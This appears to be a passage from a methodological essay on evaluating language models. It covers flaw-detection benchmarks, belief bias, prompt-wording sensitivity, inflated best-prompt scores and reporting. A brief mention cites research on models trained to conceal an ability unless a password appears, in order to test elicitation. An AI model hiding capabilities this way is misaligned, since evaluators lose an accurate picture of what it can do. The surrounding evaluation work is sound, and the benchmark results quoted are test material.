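An unsigned set of results from another tampered-experiment evaluation covers two tasks and allows an item-by-item comparison. It may belong to the same project as *Tampered ML*, since both use experimental designs from published papers, with flaws added. In the first task, four models chose the sounder of two designs, with three runs on each of 28 pairs. In the second, eight models saw only the tampered design and were asked to list all its flaws and sort them into critical, notable and minor ones. Most models had six runs on each of the 59 tampered designs. A run succeeded if another model found the planted flaw among those listed as critical or notable.

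The two tasks gave very different results for some flaws. Each cell shows the successful choices first and the successful lists second.

| Subject of the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from graphs | 1 of 3; 6 of 6 | 0 of 3; 6 of 6 | 0 of 3; 6 of 6 | 1 of 3; 6 of 6 |
| Deception by models on harmless prompts | 2 of 3; 6 of 6 | 1 of 3; 5 of 6 | 1 of 3; 3 of 6 | 1 of 3; 5 of 6 |
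| Tracing which models are related | 3 of 3; 6 of 6 | 3 of 3; 6 of 6 | 1 of 3; 6 of 6 | 1 of 3; 6 of 6 |

GPT 5.4 never chose the original graph experiment, but it listed the planted flaw every time. An evaluator might conclude that the model couldn't detect the flaw if they saw only its choices, or that it always could if they saw only its lists.

The content of the experiment suggests an explanation. One way to train a network on a graph is to make two randomly altered copies and teach the network to describe each point in the same way in both. The proposed experiment tests whether the alterations matter by including a condition with two identical copies. One network processes both copies in the original design, but the tampered design uses a separate network for each. This introduces a second change, so it is unclear which change caused any difference in the results.

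Gemini chose the tampered design in two of its three runs, and its reasoning was good. If a single network receives two identical copies, its descriptions of them will already match, so it will learn nothing from the training. This was a serious weakness in the original design. GPT 5.4 may have made the same judgement. If so, it failed three times because it disagreed with the label about which flaw was worse. *Tampered ML* also allows for imperfect originals, since its labels require only that the edit makes the design less sound in the edited respect. A model that judges the whole design can reasonably disagree with such a label.

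Opus 4.6's failures look more like an order effect. It chose correctly in all 28 first runs, but in only 35 of the 56 later ones. Where the published reasoning reveals the order, the original design came first in the first run and second in the other two. For nine pairs, Opus was right only in the first run. When it listed flaws in the tampered designs from those pairs, it included the planted type of flaw in at least five of six runs for each one. So it could generally find these flaws, but chose poorly between designs when the tampered one came first.

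Models often mention the decisive flaw but give it too little weight. Ebadian and colleagues read explanations of wrong choices and found that models had dismissed a flaw as standard practice or favored the tampered design for being more specific. One model chose a design that leaked information to the system under test because the design openly disclosed the leak.

The lists have a weakness too, because they lack clean controls. GPT 5.4 included the planted flaw in 97 percent of its attempts, but nobody asked it to list flaws in the original designs, where it might have made the same criticism. An evaluator could fix this by having models list flaws in both versions and comparing how often the planted flaw appears in each.

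### Beliefs about the conclusion

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true. A person with this bias accepts invalid arguments for believable conclusions and rejects valid arguments for unbelievable ones. In a conclusion swap, this bias can produce a correct verdict without any reasoning about the evidence.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) tested 14 models for belief bias using 160 syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The models had to say whether each conclusion followed from its premises. In one syllogism, the premises are that all flowers need water and that roses need water, and the conclusion is that roses are flowers. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, since things other than flowers need water. In another, the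 premises are that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals, and the conclusion is that whales walk. This conclusion follows from the premises, although it is false.

The measure of bias is

accuracy when logic and belief agree − accuracy when they conflict.

It averaged 10.8 points and was positive for 12 of the models. It was only 1.4 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 46.9 for Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model.

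The average is hard to interpret, however, because half of the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs" and "zimons". Poddar and colleagues count all of those conclusions as not believable. A valid argument about blargs therefore counts as a conflict between logic and belief, and an invalid one as agreement, although nobody has beliefs about blargs. The nonsense arguments make up 38 of the 78 conflicts and 42 of the 82 agreements. A model that is too quick to reject arguments would do better on the invalid ones and so appear to have belief bias. But if models handled valid and invalid nonsense equally well, the nonsense arguments would reduce the average gap, and the gap for meaningful arguments would be about twice as large, around 21 points.

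A fairer measure would use only the meaningful arguments. Comparing each one with its nonsense version could also show what difference the familiar words make, and Poddar and colleagues' materials already contain those pairs.

The comparison requires both valid and invalid arguments. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (2025), a Japanese benchmark, tests models on valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions. If asked whether the conclusion follows, a model that always answers yes would get full marks.

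Gemini 2.5 Pro's result suggests that the strongest models of 2025 had little belief bias on short logical problems, but it doesn't show how they would treat the cabin-fumes argument. Whether a syllogism's conclusion is true has no bearing on whether it follows from the premises, but when someone weighs evidence, Bayes' rule allows their earlier beliefs to affect how likely they think a conclusion is. A model could correctly judge that the figures favour acute exposure and still think chronic exposure more likely overall. The question should therefore be about what "the evidence given" favours, and the grader should check the explanation for signs that the model answered a different question.

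The crossed design with two bodies of evidence measures this bias directly. If the model judges both texts correctly in 40 percent of pairs where chronic exposure is the right answer but in only 10 percent where acute exposure is, its beliefs are probably affecting its verdicts, unless the evidence for acute exposure is harder to follow. To check, the evaluator could rewrite the texts to be about workers in an imaginary factory who breathe an invented vapour, so that the model has little reason to expect either kind of exposure. If the difference disappears, the model's beliefs probably caused it.

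None of these syllogism experiments changes the conclusion while keeping the evidence the same. Fang and colleagues did change conclusions in the papers they gave to ProReviewer, but they asked for a full review rather than a judgment of the conclusion.

### Other clues in the text

Swapping the conclusion can make it inconsistent with the rest of the text. If the introduction says that years of flying slowly damage the brain, a reader can reject "acute" without looking at the figures. The evaluator should remove such remarks, or write the evidence first and add both conclusions afterwards. To check, the evaluator can have the model judge the same text with the figures deleted. If the model still accepts the correct conclusion and rejects the rival, it is relying on something other than the figures.

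The edit itself may leave traces. *Tampered ML* used a model to screen out unnatural prose and other signs of tampering, but the edits still made some designs look more specific or more conventional, and models treated this as a sign of rigour. Traces can help a model find the flaw or lead it to prefer the flawed version. Swapping "chronic" and "acute" leaves almost no trace, and in the crossed design each conclusion is right as often as it is wrong, so its wording alone can't reveal whether it is right.

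Another risk with published material is that a model may have read the original. *Tampered ML* draws on prominent conference papers from 2024 to 2026, so a model could choose the right design by recognising it. Memory can also cause wrong answers. In one case, a model claimed to recall the original paper, misquoted it and chose the tampered design because it matched the misquotation. Newly written evidence about an invented study avoids both problems, but it must be realistic enough for experts to judge.

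## Choosing among prompts when claiming a capability

An evaluator with a well-built set of texts still has to choose how to word the question. "Does the conclusion follow from the evidence given?" is only one way to ask about the cabin-fumes argument, and a model might score 70 percent with that wording and 50 percent with another. Before using such scores to make a claim about a capability, the evaluator has to work out which wordings describe the same task, and what to do if even those give different scores.

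### Paraphrase or a different task?

A *paraphrase* is a rewording meant to leave the task unchanged, so it should change the score only by chance. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer terms that help define "the same task". The *query* is the problem itself, such as the numbers 23 and 34 in an addition test. The *prompting strategy* puts the query into words, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" The *success condition* determines which answers count as successful. A true paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the query and the success condition the same.

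A practical way to check whether two wordings set different tasks is to have careful readers look for an answer that would be right under one and wrong under the other.

| One wording | Another wording | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| "Does the evidence support the conclusion?" | "Is the conclusion supported by the evidence?" | yes |
| Options labelled A, B and C | Options labelled 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
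| "Does the evidence support the conclusion?" | "Does the evidence prove the conclusion?" | no, since evidence can support a conclusion without proving it |
| "Find the errors." | "Check whether this is correct." | no |
| A word problem | The same problem with an irrelevant number added | same correct answer, but a harder task |

"Find the errors" and "Check whether this is correct" are different requests, though people use them interchangeably. The first presupposes that there are errors. If an argument is flawed, "No, it isn't correct" fully answers the second request but not the first. "Correct" is also ambiguous, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

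An evaluator can make the two requests equivalent by stating both possible outcomes in each: "Identify any errors, or say that the argument is sound" and "Say whether the argument is sound, and if not, identify the errors". The same answers are then correct for both. A model might still score differently on them, because the first prompts it to look for errors before giving a verdict and the second prompts it to give the verdict first. Since the task is the same, the evaluator would learn something about the model from that difference.

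The irrelevant number is harder to classify. Li (2026), in *Targeted Tests for LLM Reasoning*, counts such an addition as valid because the facts and the correct answer stay the same. That is reasonable in a test of whether a model can ignore distractions, but calling the result sensitivity to paraphrase would be misleading. Li also requires a reviewer to confirm that the new prompt preserved the task and that the software read the model's final answer correctly before an answer counts as the model's error. In three rounds of tests on small sets of puzzles, the reviews confirmed 32 of 33 apparent errors, 5 of 6, and 12 of 13 distinct prompts. The software had misread few answers, but Li had designed it to handle common variations in format, and many evaluations use cruder methods.

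### Does paraphrase change the score?

Several papers in 2023 and 2024 reported that trivial changes of format could greatly change a model's score. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reviews some of them, including work by Mizrahi and colleagues, who found significant differences in accuracy between wordings, and by Voronov and colleagues, who found that no format was consistently best across models. These results suggested that the models were fragile, but Hua and colleagues suspected that the differences came from the scoring.

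One study tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the prompts for each. The versions differed in their instructions, in how they labelled the options and in how they asked for an answer. The older method of scoring multiple-choice questions takes the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, regardless of what the model would write. Scored this way, Gemma 2 9B got between 25 and 90 percent on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, depending on the version, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote out its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash compared them with the correct ones, the standard deviation was half a point.

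The models' ranking also became more stable. For four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings under two versions of the prompt rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On the graduate-level GPQA Diamond it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, perhaps because small models score close together on such hard questions. But scoring by fixed rules gave rankings as stable as the judge's on a mathematics benchmark, where the software recognised equivalent expressions.

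Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity to wording is an artifact of scoring, and the evidence is good for average scores. Individual answers were less stable. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompt versions. The verdict was the same under every version for 86 percent of the ARC-Challenge questions but only 52 percent of the GPQA Diamond questions. The agreement statistic for GPQA Diamond (a kappa of 0.67) implies that two versions picked at random gave different verdicts on at most about one question in six. An average can stay level while gains on some questions cancel losses on others, so a stable average gives little assurance to an evaluator who tests a single argument, as in the cabin-fumes exchange.

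In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) tested six embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine, for example, can find texts with similar meanings. These models can also take a short instruction about what the list will be used for, and the researchers tried about 40 instructions on each of 11 datasets. Across instructions, the standard deviation of a model's scores was typically 2 to 6 percent of their mean, but 30 to 45 percent in the worst cases. Misread answers can't explain this variation, because embedding models don't write answers.

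Each of the six models ranked first when it received its best instructions and the other five received their worst. The smallest BGE model rose from last place to first this way. This is an upper limit on what manipulation could achieve, since, as Kostiuk and Enevoldsen acknowledge, no leaderboard would let one contributor choose everyone's prompts. In a more realistic case, where one developer picks the best instructions for its own model and the others keep their defaults, the largest BGE model rose from fifth to third. The instructions were relevant to each task but not strict paraphrases of one another, and none of the models had more than 0.6 billion parameters, so the effects may not be the same size in large chat models.

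In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) reworded the judge's prompt and left the tested models' prompts unchanged. Five models acted as judges on 12 datasets, each with an original prompt and four rewordings. The judges' agreement, again measured by kappa, was 0.89 when they rated the same material repeatedly with an unchanged prompt, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings. People who followed the same five wordings had an agreement of 0.80.

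Some of the rewordings may have changed the task slightly. One prompt asked whether a reply was understandable, and another asked whether it was "clear and easy to comprehend", which is a higher standard. But human raters mostly treated the same wordings alike, so this probably explains only part of the drop. Randomness in a judge's choice of words can reduce agreement as much as rewording does. Judges usually run with some of this randomness, and when Subasic and colleagues raised it to a common level, agreement under a single unchanged prompt was only 0.39.

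Rewording the judge's prompt sometimes changed which model came out on top:

| What the judge rated | Rank correlation between wordings (Kendall's tau) | Share of rank positions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of replies in everyday dialogue | 1.00 | 0% |
| Dialogue quality, by a separate set of criteria | 0.83 | 10% |
| Overall quality of replies in conversations with personas | 0.80 | 10% |
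| Quality of summaries | 0.64 | 40% |
| Correctness of answers about a text | 0.18 | 43% |

A tau of 0.18 means that two wordings ordered about 41 percent of the pairs of models differently. The task was the one that should have left judges the least room for opinion, and their individual ratings agreed better on it than on most others. Ratings of overall quality agreed poorly, at 0.28, yet the ranking for everyday dialogue never changed. The two results are compatible. A new wording that makes a judge add one point to every rating out of ten changes all the ratings without changing the ranking. And if four strong models answer simple questions about a text almost equally well, a few changed ratings can reorder them.

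These experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they changed different things:

| Study | Whose prompt changed | What varied |
|---|---|---|
| Hua and colleagues | the tested model's | accuracy, a great deal with rigid scoring and little with a judge |
| Subasic and colleagues | the judge's | individual ratings, and on some tasks the ranking |
| Kostiuk and Enevoldsen | the embedding model's | benchmark scores and ranking |

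Hua and colleagues recommend a language model as judge, but Subasic and colleagues show that such a judge can be unstable. When Hua and colleagues tried a second judge, GPT-4o-mini, on ARC-Challenge, every model's average accuracy changed by less than a point. However, they did not reword the judge's prompt, and matching an answer to a known multiple-choice option is about the easiest kind of judging. When Subasic and colleagues had judges rate correctness against a reference answer, agreement across wordings ranged from 0.20 for the least consistent judge to 0.85 for the most consistent. Deciding whether a critique has identified a planted flaw is probably harder than matching options, so a test of critique should use several wordings of both the judge's prompt and the tested model's prompt.

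### Best, average or fixed

Suppose several wordings pass the paraphrase check but still give different scores. The table below gives invented scores for two models, assuming so many test items that chance hardly affects the results.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording 1 | 70% | 62% |
| Wording 2 | 68% | 45% |
| Wording 3 | 71% | 84% |
| Wording 4 | 67% | 49% |
| **Best wording for each model** | 71% | **84%** |
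| **Average of the four** | **69%** | 60% |
| **Wording 1 for both** | **70%** | 62% |

The *best prompt* suits an evaluator who wants to know how much a model could do for a skilled user. If the concern is that an attacker will use a model to find security flaws, B is the more worrying of the two, since the attacker needs only one wording that works. B's score of 84 percent is only a lower limit, though, because a fifth wording might raise it to 95. METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they have added is large enough. How hard evaluators should search for a better prompt depends on which users they have in mind, because users differ in skill and computing power. AISI uses elicitation experiments to represent different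 kinds of attacker.

For ordinary use, the *average over plausible prompts* is a better guide. Someone who types a request without testing alternatives will do better with A. The usual error is in choosing the prompts, because evaluators have to guess which ones people would plausibly write. If 70 percent of users wrote wording 3 and the rest were divided evenly among the other wordings, B's expected score would be 74 percent and A's would be 70 percent. Records of real requests would give better weights than an evaluator's guesses.

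*One fixed prompt for all models* makes a comparison easy to run and prevents anyone from favouring a model by working harder on its prompt. But the score then partly measures how well the prompt happens to suit each model. Model A leads by 8 points with wording 1, but model B leads by 13 with wording 3. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the European Union, recommends always scoring every model's answers in the same way. Whether the models should also get the same prompt depends on the purpose, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a suitable one.

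For most comparisons, it would be better to give every model the same set of prompts and publish the score for each prompt. Readers would then see that A is steady across wordings and that B is excellent with one but poor with two others, which they couldn't tell from a single score.

### Why the best score is usually too high

With fewer items, chance affects every score, and the highest is likely to be one that chance has helped. Suppose an evaluator tries *m* equally good prompts, each score has a standard error *s*, and the scores have a correlation *r* because the prompts share the same items. The best score will then exceed the true one by about

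e(m) × s × √(1 − r)

on average, where e(m) is the expected highest of *m* random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It is 1.16 for 5 prompts, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

If a model's true accuracy is 60 percent with each of 20 prompts, its score on 100 items has a standard error of 4.9 points. If each prompt had its own items, the scores would be uncorrelated (*r* = 0) and the best would average about 69 percent, 9 points above the true accuracy. If all the prompts share the same items, an unusually easy set raises every score together and doesn't widen the gaps between prompts. With a correlation of 0.75, the best score averages only about 4.6 points above the true accuracy. That is still enough to put the model ahead of an equally good one tested with only one prompt.

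Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, show how often the top-ranked prompt changes with the sample of questions. They wrote 20 prompts for each of two benchmarks and tested three small models on five random samples of the questions. For Mistral 7B, a different prompt came first in each of the five 200-question samples from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Phi-3-mini's rankings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were much more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.91 at the same sample size, but three different prompts still came first. The evaluator could reliably identify the bad prompts but not the best one.

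Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty for variability. They test this by choosing a prompt on four samples and scoring it on the fifth. Across 18 combinations of model, benchmark and sample size, the penalty helped in six, hurt in four and made no difference in eight. The largest gain, from 23 to 31 percent, was smaller than the variation between samples. Scoring the chosen prompt on a new sample is the more useful part of their method, because a prompt that scored highest by chance will probably score lower on new data.

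The International Network calls tuning a prompt on the items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three sets that don't overlap:

- two to five items for trying things out by hand;
- 70 to 80 percent of the items for comparing prompts and settings;
- 20 to 30 percent for the final score, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over.

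The percentages are a rule of thumb and can leave the final set too small. With 100 pairs of cabin-fumes texts, the final set would have only 25, and a score near 50 percent would have a standard error of 10 points. With so few items, it may be better to tune on fewer and keep more for the final set. If the evaluator sees the final score, changes the prompt and runs the test again, the final set has become a tuning set.

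Testing a prompt on new items removes the advantage of luck but doesn't rule out every kind of overfitting. If every text in both the original and new sets confuses chronic with acute exposure, a prompt about that confusion will do equally well on both and may be useless elsewhere. The best-case scores in Kierans and colleagues' study of moral arguments were not even checked on new items.

### When a prompt supplies the skill

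A high score on new items shows that the model succeeds with that prompt, but not whether the success is due to the model or the prompt. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a particular prompt, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries" to. In their sense, a model tries to do a task if aiming at that task best explains its output.

This condition excludes success by coincidence. Suppose a user writes "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is right, but the model isn't adding. Harding and Sharadin test for this by changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23 and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. The model told to output 57 fails the first check because it would still answer 57.

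Conclusion swaps and paraphrases fit this test well. Replacing "chronic" with "acute" is a relevant change and should alter the verdict, while rewording the question is irrelevant and should not. A prompt such as "This argument confuses two kinds of exposure. Explain how" gives the model the verdict, so it can produce a convincing criticism of the flawed version and much the same criticism of the sound one.

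Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards outputs that fail the test, because a model that wasn't trying gives no evidence of inability. But a model that examines the argument and can't see what difference the swap makes will also give the same verdict twice. The procedure would classify it as not having tried and discard its failure, which is evidence of inability. Harding and Sharadin accept that their behavioural test is only one way of assessing whether a model tries, and warn against drawing conclusions when few outputs pass it.

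An evaluator could check whether the model is using the evidence by making a coarser change, such as replacing the injury figures with figures on cabin temperature. If the model still answers that the conclusion follows, it probably isn't assessing the inference. If it rejects the inference from the temperature figures but accepts both "chronic" and "acute", it is assessing the inference and failing, so its failure should count.

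METR has a more practical rule for deciding which help is fair. If a failure would disappear once the evaluator added the same piece of general advice to the prompt for every task, METR calls it *spurious*, and the evaluator should fix it. Examples are a model that doesn't know today's date, misunderstands its tools or refuses a harmless request. If the model lacks a hint that only a particular task needs, that is a *real* failure, and it stands. METR also recognises *tradeoffs*, where a fix helps with some tasks and causes trouble with others. It describes the scheme as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and designed it mainly for agents, but it transfers easily to prompts for critique:

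| Addition to the prompt | Verdict under METR's rule |
|---|---|
| "Disagree with the author if the argument is unsound." | fair, since it suits any argument |
| "Consider whether a rival explanation fits the evidence equally well." | a tradeoff, since it may cause false objections where no rival fits |
| "Acute exposure would not produce injuries that rise with hours flown." | supplies a step of the reasoning |

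The advice about rival explanations is the hardest of these to judge. If every planted flaw in a test is a neglected rival, the advice works like a targeted prompt and gives away part of the answer each time. It is only one useful habit among many when the test has ten kinds of flaw. Whether a prompt elicits a skill or supplies one therefore depends on the test and the claim being made, as well as the wording. As with the graded hints, success with the advice shows that the model can compare two explanations, not that it would think of the rival by itself.

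An evaluator can measure how much difference help makes instead of arguing about whether it is fair. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper about models that handle both images and text, separates a task from its prerequisites and scores the model without help, with correct prerequisites, and with false ones. For the cabin-fumes argument, the prerequisites are the patterns of injury each kind of exposure would cause. Suppose a model judges 30 percent of pairs correctly unaided, 75 percent with the right patterns and 10 percent with the patterns reversed. It can compare figures with a prediction, but it has trouble producing the prediction and doesn't detect a false one. If it still scored 30 percent with the right patterns, the problem would be the comparison itself.

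It is harder to establish that a model *can't* do something. On Harding and Sharadin's account, one suitable set of conditions is enough for a capability, so showing that a model lacks it would mean ruling out every such set, which no list of prompts can do. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have elicited hidden capabilities from models long after release. The paper tests elicitation techniques on models trained to conceal an ability unless the prompt contains a password, and METR suggests using such a model to check an evaluation. If the evaluation misses an ability the model is known to have, its negative results deserve little trust.

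Repeating a prompt narrows the range of plausible success rates for that prompt only. Even 128 failures in a row, the number that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses in setting its cut-off for tasks out of a model's reach, are compatible with a success rate of about 2.3 percent, and they are little evidence of how the model would do with a prompt nobody tried. The same paper treats a task as within a model's reach only if the success rate is well above zero, so one lucky answer in a thousand does not count as a capability.

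### What to report

Many of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited left out basic settings, and a score chosen from many prompts needs more explanation than most. The report should make clear which claim the score is meant to support and how the evaluator arrived at it:

- **The claim.** State in advance whether it concerns the most the model could do, its ordinary performance or its rank among other models. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, offer a protocol for registering such decisions before an evaluation and reporting on them afterwards.
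- **The prompts.** Print every wording in full, including those that did badly, with the reason for each change. AISI has its researchers report negative results as well as positive ones, partly so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts.
- **The search.** Say how many prompts each model received, which items served for tuning and which produced the final score. METR treats a much higher score on the tuning items as a warning of overfitting.
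- **The model.** Give the version, the company that ran it, the date, the reasoning effort and the randomness setting.
- **The scoring.** Print the judge's prompt, and report how well its verdicts matched human ones and whether they survived a rewording.
- **The results.** Give hit and false-alarm rates for each prompt, with their uncertainty.
- **The failures.** METR asks evaluators to read every run that fell short of the best possible result and describe why the model failed. This is how an evaluator finds out that a model refused, misread the request or gave a reasonable answer that the key didn't allow for.

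An average should also come with a measure of reliability. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives a *ceiling*, the share of tasks that a model solves on at least one attempt, and a *floor*, the share it solves on every attempt. In one of its invented examples, a model solves nine of ten tasks on at least one of four attempts but none on all four, so the ceiling is 90 percent and the floor is 0. The same measures work across wordings, but a high ceiling means little without a comparison with guessing. A model that tossed a coin for each text would judge both members of a pair correctly under at least one of 12 wordings 97 percent of the time.

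For the cabin-fumes test, an invented result might read: "We chose one of 12 wordings on 150 pairs. With that wording, the model judged both versions correctly in 62 percent of 100 new pairs (95 percent interval 52 to 71). On those new pairs, the 12 wordings averaged 48 percent and ranged from 31 to 65." The chosen wording didn't score highest on the new pairs, which is common when several are about equally good. The evaluator should still report 62 percent, because switching to the wording that got 65 would bring back the bias the new pairs were meant to remove.
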